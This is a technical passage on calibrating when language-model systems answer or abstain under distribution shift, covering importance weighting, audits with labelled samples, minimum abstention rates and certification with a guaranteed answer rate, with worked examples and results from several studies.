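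Reviewing can also account for most of the cost. In the example, the policy makes 1,000 first attempts, 500 retrievals and 200 escalations. If these cost 1, 3 and 100 units each, reviewing accounts for 89% of the total of 22,500 units. The operator can estimate these volumes before deployment by running the policy on unlabelled prompts, because the scores alone determine where each question goes. If the reviewers have time for only 100 questions, the system has to abstain on the other 100 or raise τ₂ and accept more errors. The limit on the system's own errors is the same whether it abstains or escalates, so the operator can't use it to choose between them.

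Adding more stages soon brings little benefit. In *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026), policies with two models were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model within the same budget. On four of the five datasets, a third model added at most 0.9 points at any budget and at most 0.5 points at nearly all budgets, even when the researchers chose and tested the policies on the same data, which favours complicated policies.

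## What unlabelled prompts cannot show about the error rate

Importance weights correct for a change in which questions people ask, but not for a change in how often the model gets a given question wrong. Let e_S(x) be the chance that the model's answer to question x was wrong at calibration, and e_T(x) the chance that it is wrong in deployment. Let A(x) be 1 if the system answers x and 0 if it abstains.

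The joint error rate in deployment is the average of A · e_T over the target. Splitting e_T into e_S and the change e_T − e_S, and using the weights to move the e_S part to the source, gives

joint error rate = E_S[w · A · e_S] + E_T[A · (e_T − e_S)].

The weighted rule limits only the weighted source error, E_S[w · A · e_S]. The rest of the error on deployed questions is the change term, which equals the answer rate times the average rise in the chance of error over the deployed questions that the system answers. The selective error rate divides the error by the answer rate, so it rises by that whole average.

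Deployment prompts show how common each kind of question is and, once the system has scored them, how many it will answer. They contain no information about e_T, which could be anywhere between 0 and 1. Without further assumptions, an operator knows only that the joint error rate is between zero and the answer rate. In the 100-question example, the weighted estimate was 6.25%, but the true rate could be as high as 35%.

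*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that, for an arbitrary classifier, labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs determine the target accuracy only if assumptions about the shift fix how labels depend on inputs in the target. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) construct two targets with identical inputs but different labels in one region. A method without target labels behaves the same way in both, so if it is valid in both, its prediction sets are needlessly large in one. An abstention rule that keeps the joint error rate below 5% under every possible change in how labels depend on inputs can answer at most 5% of questions.

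An operator can limit the possible rise in the error rate by assuming a limit on the change. If the chance of error on any answered question rises by at most 5 percentage points and the system answers 80% of questions, the joint error rate rises by at most 4 points. The operator would then have to calibrate to 1% to stay within a 5% limit. But the data can't confirm this assumption. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, point out that covariate shift can't be tested directly either. In their simulations, larger changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes made every estimator they compared more biased, including their own, which tolerates moderate errors in the weights.

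### Twice the errors from the same prompts

Suppose a system answers 800 of 1,000 calibration questions about tax rules and gets 40 of them wrong. The standard test gives (40 + 1)/1,001 = 4.1%, which passes a 5% limit. The government then changes some tax rates, which makes 40 of the correct answers wrong. People still ask the same questions, and the model gives the same answers with the same risk scores.

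| | At calibration | After the tax change |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weight of every question | 1 | 1 |
| Effective sample size | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Questions answered | 800 | 800 |
| Result of the test, using the old labels | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| True joint error rate | 4% | 8% |
| True selective error rate | 5% | 10% |

The change term is 80% × 5 points = 4 points. A classifier trained to distinguish calibration questions from deployed ones would do no better than guessing, because the questions have not changed. The weights are already exact, so a better method of estimating them would not change τ.

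### Causes of a changed error relation

| Cause | Effect | Trace in unlabelled logs |
|---|---|---|
| Facts go out of date | The correct answer changes | None |
| Someone edits the document collection | The system retrieves other passages | Other documents, perhaps other scores |
| The provider updates the model | The same prompt gets another answer | Perhaps other answers and scores |
| The operator changes the decoding settings | The model's probabilities change | Other scores and often another answer rate |
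| Graders adopt a new standard | The same answer gets another label | None |

If the risk scores change, the system also answers different questions, so the change term includes errors on questions the old system would not have answered.

A shift visible in the logs is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how the error rate has changed. In the prompt-template experiment from *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the selective error rate far above its 10% limit. Rewording the prompt in formal academic language left the rate at 7.8%, and recalibrating made no difference.

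Systems that retrieve documents have more parts that can change. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested calibrated filters that remove doubtful claims from these systems' answers. Some scoring methods seemed to withstand a shift in the calibration data when Qwen3-4B did the scoring, but they did worse with Llama-3.2-3B. The paper concludes that operators must collect calibration data with the generator and scorer they will deploy.

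An operator who rents a model may not know when it changes. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) audited four models for bias in investment decisions in September 2025 and returned to them a year later. Providers had retired two and withdrawn a third from the access route the audit used. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of what it was. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, in documents they can edit at any time. The study measured bias, not wrong answers, but an error rate measured on a rented model can go out of date in the same way.

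The grader can change too, especially if it is a language model. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared successive versions of models that score essays. All five version changes shifted how severely the model graded, by more than chance would explain. In the tax example, a new grader that rejected one in twenty of the answers the old one accepted would raise the count from 40 errors to 78, even though the answers were the same.

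### An audit of changed inference settings

The most detailed measurements concern decoding settings and numerical precision. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on four benchmarks with fixed lists of options. They kept the questions, prompt templates and trained models the same, and varied two settings:

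- the precision of the model's parameters (16, 8 or 4 bits), which operators reduce to save memory
- the temperature (0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2), which controls how evenly the model spreads its probability over the options.

A two-option question shows how temperature can break the guarantee. Suppose that at temperature 1 the model gives the wrong option 80% and the correct one 20%, or odds of 4 to 1. Raising the temperature to 2 takes the square root of those odds, so the correct option gets 33%. Lowering it to 0.5 squares them, so the correct option gets 6%. A cut-off that keeps every option above 30% therefore includes the correct answer at temperature 2 but drops it at 0.5.

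For the main test, Doula and Mühlhäuser deployed the models at 4 bits and temperature 0.5. They calibrated at these settings and at each of the other eleven combinations, aiming for 90% set coverage. The table averages their results over the eight models.

| Benchmark | Coverage, same settings | Coverage, average of other settings | Coverage, worst other setting | Coverage, largest cut-off | Set size, same settings | Set size, largest cut-off |
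|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% | 91.9% | 7.11 | 7.45 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% | 91.5% | 2.04 | 2.09 |
| DBpedia-14 (article topics) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% | 92.2% | 1.61 | 1.99 |
| MobileActions (phone commands) | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% | 91.3% | 1.05 | 1.07 |

On MMLU-Pro, mismatched calibration settings lowered coverage by 26 percentage points on average, and by 39 in the worst case. On DBpedia-14, they lowered Qwen2.5-3B's coverage to 79.5% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's to 94.6%. Doula and Mühlhäuser offer no theory that would predict the size or direction of the effect for a new model. They conclude that temperature and precision can each cause failures alone, but their averages don't separate the two, because the calibration settings always varied in both.

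Their simplest remedy is to compute a cut-off for each known combination of settings and use the largest. A larger cut-off can only add options to a set, so coverage reaches at least 90% whichever of these combinations the operator deploys. The "largest cut-off" columns show that this worked on average on all four benchmarks.

In the table, the remedy seems to add few options to the sets because the deployed settings already needed a large cut-off, although Gemma-2-2B's sets on DBpedia-14 grew from 3.5 options to 6.0. The increase should be greater at a high temperature, where the probabilities are more even and a cut-off chosen for temperature 0.5 would exclude few options. A more elaborate method, which estimates the current settings from the model's outputs, gave even larger sets, averaging 4.96 of the 5 options for Qwen2.5-3B on CommonsenseQA.

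A lower threshold τ is more cautious because the system answers fewer questions, so the operator would calibrate τ for each combination and use the smallest. This keeps the joint error rate within its limit under every combination. It doesn't reliably limit the selective error rate, which can rise when τ falls. To control that rate, the operator would have to certify a single τ under every combination.

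Either way, the protection covers only the settings on the list. Adding a setting is fairly easy for multiple-choice questions, since the operator can rerun the model and reuse the answer key. For open-ended questions, someone has to grade the new answers.

### Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction

An operator might hope that a full account of the uncertainty would reveal a changed error relation. The Bayesian method of Lou and Luo generates plausible values for the deployed error rate by multiplying the weights by exponential random numbers E₁, …, Eₙ₊₁. Each draw gives the value

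(w₁E₁L₁(τ) + … + wₙEₙLₙ(τ) + w̄Eₙ₊₁) / (w₁E₁ + … + wₙEₙ + w̄Eₙ₊₁),

where w̄ is the average weight of a deployed question. Repeating this many times gives the posterior distribution of the error rate, provided that the weights are correct and the error relation hasn't changed.

In the tax example, the posterior has a mean of 4.1% and a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, both before and after the tax change. The true rate of 8% is about six standard deviations above that mean.

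Lou and Luo tested the method with a 10% error limit, which it was meant to exceed in at most 5% of trials. The table shows how often each rule exceeded the limit.

| Test | Bayesian rule without weights | Weighted conformal rule | Lou and Luo's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated regression | 92.3% | 42.8% | 5.0% |
| Wealth estimates from satellite images | 29.0% | 18.7% | 1.6% |
| Classifying pictures of clothes | 100% | 45.0% | 6.5% |

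The weighted conformal rule limits only the average error rate over calibration sets, so its frequent failures on individual sets don't contradict its guarantee. The satellite test excluded 1,853 of 2,600 data splits because the countries in them overlapped too little. The simulated and clothing tests changed only the mix of inputs, so neither shows how the method behaves when the relation between inputs and errors changes.

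For that case, Lou and Luo prove a bound that makes no use of the posterior. With high probability over the calibration set, the deployed error rate is at most

α + (weight error × spread) + change + sampling margin.

The weight error is the average of |ŵ − w| over the source. The spread is half the difference between the highest and lowest chance of error on any question, and the change is the largest absolute value of the change term at any threshold. In the earlier example, the operator underestimated the specialist share by 10 points, which gave a weight error of 0.2. Error rates ran from 5% to 20%, so the spread was 7.5 points. The product of the weight error and the spread is 1.5 points, which equals the error that the wrong weights caused.

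The operator can compute the sampling margin if the weights are bounded and can estimate the spread from calibration data. The weight error is harder to assess, because a low effective sample size indicates extreme weights but doesn't reveal weights that are too even. In the clothing test, the shift depended on the entropy of the classifier's probabilities, which a logistic model given only the raw probabilities couldn't represent. The estimated weights were too close to 1, the effective sample size stayed near 80% of the full sample, and the method exceeded its limit in 28.0% of trials. Adding the entropy and two other confidence measures to the model's inputs reduced this to 6.5%.

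No statistic from unlabelled data can measure a change in the error rate. The effective sample size, the classifier's accuracy and the width of the posterior can all look normal while the error rate exceeds its limit. Lou and Luo conclude that only labels can show whether it has.

### How embeddings can create the problem

Compressing prompts into embeddings can break the assumption even when it holds for the prompts themselves, as in the earlier example of two countries' tax laws. The weights may then show no sign of the problem. If an embedding places all routine and specialist questions at the same point, a rise in the share of specialist questions does not change the distribution of embeddings. Every weight is 1, even if the error rate has risen from 3.8% to 11%.

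*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes this failure for learned representations. Only an invertible representation, which maps no two inputs to the same point, is certain to preserve the assumption for arbitrary distributions. The error bound of Jiao and colleagues includes a term for the mismatch that non-invertible representations can leave between source and target.

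Unlike outdated facts, this problem can be addressed using the prompts, because they show whether a question is routine or specialist. A richer embedding could capture that difference, although it tends to make the weights more extreme. The operator could also add the risk score to the classifier's inputs, so that the weights at least reflect a change in how many prompts have high risk scores.

### A small labelled audit

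The direct way to check the error rate is to grade a random sample of the system's current answers. The sample comes from deployment, so this check needs no weights and no assumption about the shift. If the true selective error rate were 10% or more, the chance of drawing m answers without an error would be at most 0.9^m, which is 5.2% for m = 28 and 4.7% for m = 29. Finding no errors in 29 sampled answers therefore supports a selective error rate below 10% with 95% confidence.

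A good system can easily fail an audit this small. The table gives the sample size needed if the audit allows some errors, and the chance that systems with true error rates of 2% and 5% would pass.

| Errors allowed | Answers to grade | Chance of passing at 2% | Chance of passing at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 56% | 23% |
| 1 | 46 | 77% | 32% |
| 2 | 61 | 88% | 41% |
| 3 | 76 | 93% | 47% |

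With 300 answers and up to 21 errors allowed, a system with a 5% error rate would pass more than 90% of the time.

The operator has to choose the sample size before seeing the results. Someone who grades 29 answers, finds one error and then extends the sample to 46 gives the system a second chance to pass. A system with a 10% error rate would pass this two-step audit 7.2% of the time, not 5%.

The sample also has to be random. User complaints are a poor substitute because people tend to miss plausible errors. Ulichney and Coston study a similar problem in hospitals, where test results exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. In their partly simulated data, correcting for covariate shift alone gave biased error estimates, and the bias grew as the choice of whom to test depended more on the patient's characteristics.

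Checking several groups of questions separately takes more labels. To certify five groups with 95% overall confidence, the operator can allow each group a 1% chance of a false pass, which requires 44 error-free answers per group, or 220 in total. Han and colleagues apply the same binomial calculation to prediction sets with a separate threshold for each class. They prove that the number of labels needed to estimate K thresholds to a given accuracy grows in proportion to K log K.

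Setting a new threshold after a failed audit takes further labels. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a limited number of new labels to train a second classifier that predicts where the old model fails, and builds those predictions into the prediction sets. The method requires no assumption about the kind of shift.

Even a successful audit can miss errors. If one kind of question accounts for 1% of answers, a sample of 29 has a 75% chance of including none of that kind, so the system could get every such question wrong without the audit detecting it. Outdated reference answers would also hide the errors that the operator is looking for.

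The audit result also describes only the period that the sample came from. If the provider replaces the model the next day, the result won't reflect the change. Facchini therefore recommends that providers attach a version record to every response and that operators repeat audits whenever the model changes. Version records don't capture changes in the world, so regular checks are also needed. *WATCH* (2025) monitors a system continuously by betting against the p-values from weighted conformal prediction. A large gain suggests that the error relation has changed or that the inputs have shifted more than the weights can account for, but detecting a change in the error relation requires a steady supply of labels. With monthly audits and 10,000 answers a month, a rise in the selective error rate from 5% to 10% just after an audit would add about 500 wrong answers before the next audit.

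## How many questions can be answered within the risk limit

A system that abstains on every question meets any error limit, and some calibrated systems abstain on nearly every question. In the MMLU tests of *PromptShift-CRC*, for example, every method flagged at least 99.9% of steps for intervention. The share of questions a system can answer within the limit depends on how often the model is wrong and how well the risk score identifies its wrong answers. Proving that a system can answer a given share within the limit also takes data, sometimes far more than an operator has.

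### The minimum abstention rate

Let μ be the average loss if the model answered every deployed question, and let M be the largest loss that a single answer can have. For yes-or-no errors, μ is the error rate without abstention and M is 1. If μ is above a selective limit α, the system has to abstain on at least

(μ − α) / (M − α)

of the questions. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a short proof. Let p be the answer rate. The answered questions contribute at most αp to μ, because their average loss is at most α. The unanswered ones contribute at most M(1 − p), because no loss exceeds M. Therefore μ ≤ αp + M(1 − p), and solving for 1 − p gives the bound.

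With M = 1 and α = 0.10, the system must abstain on at least 22% of questions if the model's error rate is 30%, and on at least 44% if it is 50%. To reach these minimums, it would have to abstain only on questions the model gets wrong. For example, if the model gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong, the system would withhold 222 wrong answers and release the other 778 answers, including 78 wrong ones.

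A joint limit requires slightly less abstention. Each withheld answer removes at most one error, so the system must abstain on at least μ − α of the questions. The table compares these minimums with the abstention rates needed with a useless risk score, for limits of 10%.

| Error rate without abstention | Selective limit, perfect score | Joint limit, perfect score | Selective limit, useless score | Joint limit, useless score |
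|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6% | 5% | 100% | 33% |
| 30% | 22% | 20% | 100% | 67% |
| 50% | 44% | 40% | 100% | 80% |
| 80% | 78% | 70% | 100% | 88% |

Under a selective limit, the score can determine whether the system answers most questions or none. For yes-or-no errors, the system abstains more than the minimum only because the score ranks some wrong answers above correct ones. With graded losses, it may also exceed the minimum because it has to withhold answers that are only partly wrong. If losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the limit is 0.25, the formula gives a minimum of 33%, but the system would have to abstain on 50% of questions even with a perfect score.

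μ is an average over deployed questions, so a shift changes the minimum abstention rate. Suppose the model gets 20% of routine questions and 60% of specialist ones wrong. If 20% of questions are specialist, μ is 28% and the minimum abstention rate is 20%. If half are specialist, μ is 40% and the minimum is 33%. Importance weights can help the operator estimate the new μ, but no weighting method can get below the minimum. With 1,000 labelled questions from deployment, the true minimum could be about 4 percentage points lower than the estimate, at 95% confidence.

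### How often calibration succeeded in practice

Kotte tested six open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters on eight datasets. The tasks were question answering, multiple-choice questions, finding names in text and extracting fields into JSON. The table shows the error rates of the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models and the minimum abstention rate each needs to keep errors at or below 10% of the answers it gives.

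| Dataset | 3B: error rate | 3B: minimum abstention | 72B: error rate | 72B: minimum abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 55% | 50% | 27% | 19% |
| Natural Questions | 84% | 82% | 70% | 67% |
| MMLU, science | 53% | 48% | 28% | 20% |
| MMLU, humanities | 35% | 28% | 17% | 8% |

Neither model had a certified threshold at the 10% limit on any of these datasets. Across 716 combinations of model, dataset, risk score and limit, with limits from 5% to 20%, Hoeffding's bound certified 51, an empirical Bernstein bound certified 72, and a betting test certified 80. The betting test multiplies an imaginary stake after each low-loss answer and certifies a threshold once the stake has grown tenfold. No certified threshold led to a risk above its limit on the test data. Most successes came where losses varied little. The betting test certified 72 of 88 such combinations, but only 8 of the other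 628. With a 40% limit, the best bound certified 13% of the question-answering combinations and 19% of the multiple-choice ones.

Kotte attributes the failures at strict limits mainly to high error rates, but the minimum abstention rate cannot explain all of them. On the humanities dataset, the 72B model could answer up to 92% of questions and still meet that minimum. Weak risk scores are one likely cause. The 72B model had only two scores, both based on token probabilities, and their average AUROC across models was about 0.54 on that dataset, where 0.5 is chance. Agreement between sampled answers reached an AUROC of 0.67 there and 0.82 on TriviaQA.

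The search procedure can also prevent certification. It starts at the strictest threshold that leaves at least 20 calibration answers, relaxes it step by step and stops at the first failure. Under a 10% limit, even if every answer is correct, Hoeffding's bound needs 150 answers to pass, the Bernstein bound 71 and the betting test 49. With a finely graded score, the search can therefore stop at the first threshold it tries, even when a later one would have passed. A failure to certify in these experiments does not mean that no threshold could have met the limit.

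### The same limits under a shift

Kotte tested distribution shift by calibrating on one dataset, such as TriviaQA, and deploying on another, such as Natural Questions. The models' average losses on the new datasets ranged from 40% to 84%, so meeting a 10% selective risk limit required abstaining on at least 33% to 82% of questions. A fixed threshold exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 runs, as did a version of adaptive conformal inference at each of seven step sizes. The runs that stayed within the limit answered almost no questions.

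The adaptive method controls only the joint error rate. At a joint rate of 10%, a system that answers half the questions has a selective error rate of 20%. A correctly weighted threshold for the selective error rate could have met the limit, but only by abstaining at least as often as the formula requires.

A monitor that received the outcome of every question, including those it did not answer, stayed within the limit in all 16 runs. On streams where the limit was attainable, it answered 65 to 97% of inputs. Kotte argues that outcomes for answered questions alone can't guarantee staying within the limit, because an adversary could make the first released answer wrong and push the running error rate to 100%. But the same adversary would defeat this monitor, which also has to answer or abstain before it receives the outcome. The 16 runs are therefore evidence that full feedback helps on these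 datasets, but they don't show that it protects against every shift.

### Adding a minimum answer rate

An operator who needs automation can require a minimum answer rate, β, in addition to the selective limit. Yu and Liu certify both requirements without a shift, and *Certify or Refuse* studies the same pair under covariate shift. A valid procedure may refuse to certify a threshold any number of times, but its probability of certifying one that violates either requirement must be at most δ. Bai and Jin's SCoRE limits errors under a shift without guaranteeing any answer rate.

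The attainable answer rate is the share of deployed questions the system can answer if it starts with those least likely to be answered wrongly and stops when the average chance of error among the answered questions reaches α. Suppose that 60% of questions each have a 4% chance of error and the other 40% each have a 30% chance. With a 10% limit, the system can answer all of the first group and just under half of the second, or 78% of questions in total. The model's overall error rate is 14.4%, so the earlier formula would allow an answer rate of 95%. Reaching that rate would require knowing which answers are wrong, but the score only identifies which questions have a 30% chance of error.

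If the operator demands an answer rate of 70%, the system's errors can stay as low as 5.4% of all questions, while the limit allows 7%. The margin of 1.6 points equals κs. Here s is the slack, the 8 points between the attainable rate and the minimum, and κ is the 20 points by which the last questions' chance of error exceeds the limit. The labelled data have to be precise enough to detect this margin. Sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the two data requirements grow in proportion to

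- β / (κs)² for labelled source questions, which show how often the system errs
- β / s² for unlabelled target prompts, which show how often it answers.

Raising the minimum from 70% to 74% halves the slack and roughly quadruples both requirements. *Certify or Refuse* proves that any valid procedure given only a cap on the weights needs samples of this order, and that such samples are enough when the weights are known, up to constant and logarithmic factors. If the weights are known, the operator can also estimate the answer rate from labelled source questions.

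Simulations agreed with the predicted growth in the number of labels needed. In the family of simulated problems that satisfied the theorem's conditions, this number was proportional to the slack raised to the power −2.002. In two other families, halving the slack multiplied the number by about 3.1 and 3.6.

### Why a cap on the weights is not enough

If the operator knows only an upper bound on the weights, certification can fail at any sample size. *Certify or Refuse* proves this with two cases that produce almost the same data, even though a certificate would be correct in only one of them.

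In one example, the selective limit and the minimum answer rate are both 50%. A quarter of the source questions have a 47.5% chance of error, just under the limit. Another 31% belong to many tiny groups arranged in pairs, and the model gets 70% of the questions wrong in one group of each pair and 30% wrong in the other. It gets 70% of the remaining questions wrong. To answer half of the deployed questions within the limit, the system would therefore have to answer most of the paired ones.

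The two groups in a pair are equally common in the source, but one has a weight of 1.5 under deployment and the other 0.5.

| | Riskier group gets the larger weight | Safer group gets the larger weight |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on paired questions in deployment | 60% | 40% |
| Attainable answer rate | 44% | 75% |
| Can any threshold keep both promises? | No | Yes |

Labelled source questions show which group in a pair is riskier, and deployed prompts show which is more common. The operator can combine these facts only with a labelled question and a deployed prompt from the same pair. The riskier group varies at random from pair to pair, so observing one pair gives no information about the others. For any sample size, the proof uses enough pairs that such a match almost never occurs. A procedure that certified more than half the time when certification was possible would therefore also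 certify more than a quarter of the time when it was impossible. This would violate the guarantee of any procedure whose permitted failure probability is 12.5% or less.

The theorem describes a worst case, in which the weights rise and fall sharply across ever smaller groups as the sample grows. Real shifts may be much smoother, but an operator who relies on smoothness adds an assumption, like the log-linear ratio in CoFact. The paper proves the result only for the 50% settings, not for a stricter limit such as 10%.

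### How fixed groups restore certification

Certification becomes possible again if the operator fixes a finite list of groups in advance and every question within a group has the same weight. The operator then has to estimate only one weight per group. *Certify or Refuse* uses the following procedure.

1. Split the labelled source questions into two parts, and do the same with the unlabelled target prompts.
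2. Use one part of each to estimate every group's weight, and calculate a margin for errors in those estimates.
3. For each threshold, use the other labelled part to compute an upper bound on the weighted total of (loss − α) over answered questions. The bound must be below zero by at least the margin.
4. Use the other unlabelled part to compute a lower bound on the answer rate, which must be at least β.
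5. Of the thresholds that pass both tests, choose the one with the highest guaranteed answer rate. If none passes, refuse and report which test failed.

The procedure requires that, at each threshold, either all of the questions in a group are answered or none are, so the operator has to group questions by risk score as well as by topic. Four topics and 16 score bands already make 64 groups. In one simulation with about a million samples, the procedure certified every time with 4 groups, 72% of the time with 8, and never with 16 or more.

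The guarantee also fails if the weights vary within groups. In simulations where the more error-prone questions became more common within each group, the procedure certified thresholds that exceeded the risk limit, and nothing in the prompts could have revealed this.

### The 1,024-cell simulation

The main simulation covered 1,024 combinations of settings, with at least 1,000 runs of each. The permitted failure probability was 5%.

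| Method | Cells with certificates | Cells where failures significantly exceeded 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Known weights | 583 | 0 |
| Estimated group weights | 8 | 0 |
| Weighted conformal threshold | 40 | 40 |
| Error limit only, no minimum answer rate | 112 | 108 |
| Estimates used without a safety margin | 1,024 | 662 |
| Worst-case weights | 0 | 0 |

The first two methods never certified a threshold that violated either guarantee. With estimated weights, this is largely because the method certified a threshold in fewer than 1% of cells. A separate test with only four groups shows that it can certify thresholds when it has enough data. It did so in every run with 262,144 labelled questions and as many prompts when the slack was 20 points, and with 1,048,576 of each when the slack was 12 points. None of its 16,297 certificates was wrong.

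In one setting of the main simulation, the method with estimated weights needed 64 times as many samples as the method with known weights to certify in every run. Weight estimation may not explain the whole gap, because the two methods also divide the failure probability differently. Replacing the risk test with a betting test inspired by SCoRE made little difference.

The weighted conformal threshold failed wherever it produced a certificate, but the simulation required a guarantee that its theorem does not provide. The theorem bounds set coverage or the joint error rate, on average over calibration sets. The simulation required a limit on the selective error rate and a minimum answer rate, both with 95% confidence.

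### From SQuAD to NewsQA

*Certify or Refuse* also tests the procedure on real questions. The researchers calibrated on SQuAD, where the model finds answers in Wikipedia passages, and deployed on NewsQA, which uses news articles. They required a selective error rate of at most 10% and an answer rate of at least 60%, with 95% confidence. An answer counted as correct if its F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, was at least 0.5.

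The procedure refused in all 1,000 runs for each model, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The researchers then used the labels of 4,212 NewsQA questions to estimate how many the systems could have answered within the risk limit.

| | Llama-3-8B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Attainable answer rate, 10% limit | 5% | 21% |
| 95% interval | 3.5–13% | 16–28% |

With a 20% limit, DeepSeek's estimated rate rose to 52.5%, still below 60%. Refusing was therefore probably correct for both models. A method that used the estimates without a safety margin certified Llama in 99.9% of runs, and 27.8% of the answers it released were wrong.

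The refusals are weak evidence that the target was unattainable. In the four-group simulation, the procedure needed 262,144 labelled questions even with 20 points of slack, and SQuAD has a little over 100,000. The procedure would probably have refused here even if an answer rate of 60% had been attainable. The main evidence that the target was unattainable comes from the later estimates, which used labels from NewsQA.

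With a stronger model that got fewer than 10% of NewsQA questions wrong, the system could answer all of them within the limit. DeepSeek was wrong on 21.9% of its answers at an answer rate of 61%, so a system would have to cut that error rate by more than half to meet both demands. A better risk score could achieve part of that reduction without changing the model. A higher attainable rate would also increase the slack and reduce the amount of data needed, but an operator with 100,000 labels might still get a refusal.

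One pair of datasets cannot separate the effect of the shift from the difficulty of NewsQA or the strictness of the grading. If the grader rejected 15% of correct answers, even a model that answered every question correctly would appear to exceed the limit. Attainable answer rates could also be very different for other subjects, open-ended questions, or a shift towards easier questions.

### Weights of the answered questions

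Operators often judge a set of weights by its effective sample size, but that figure includes questions that the system never answers, which add nothing to the variance of the selective test. *Certify or Refuse* proposes applying the same formula to the answered questions alone:

(sum of their weights)² / (sum of their squared weights).

In the 100-question example, the system answered 40 routine questions, each weighted 0.625, and 4 specialist ones, each weighted 2.5. The formula gives an effective sample size of 35²/40.6, or about 30, for these 44 questions, compared with 64 for all 100.

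The two figures can also differ in the other direction. Suppose one of 1,000 calibration questions has a weight of 300 and the other 999 have weights of about 0.7. The overall effective sample size is 11. If the system abstains on the heavily weighted question and answers 600 of the others, the effective sample size among the answered questions is 600, because their weights are equal. An operator looking only at the overall figure might reject a threshold that they could certify with the data.

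The evidence for the new measure comes mainly from one family of 640 simulated problems. In that family, the number of labels the estimated-weight procedure needed had a rank correlation of 0.94 in absolute value with the measure for answered questions, and 0.03 with the overall effective sample size. In a second family, the correlation with the measure was only 0.50, and 162 of the 640 problems reached the simulation's cap on sample size. Results for known weights did not support the measure. The paper's upper bounds on how much data is needed depend on the squared weights of answered questions, but it remains unproved that two problems with the same overall effective sample size can differ in difficulty for this reason.
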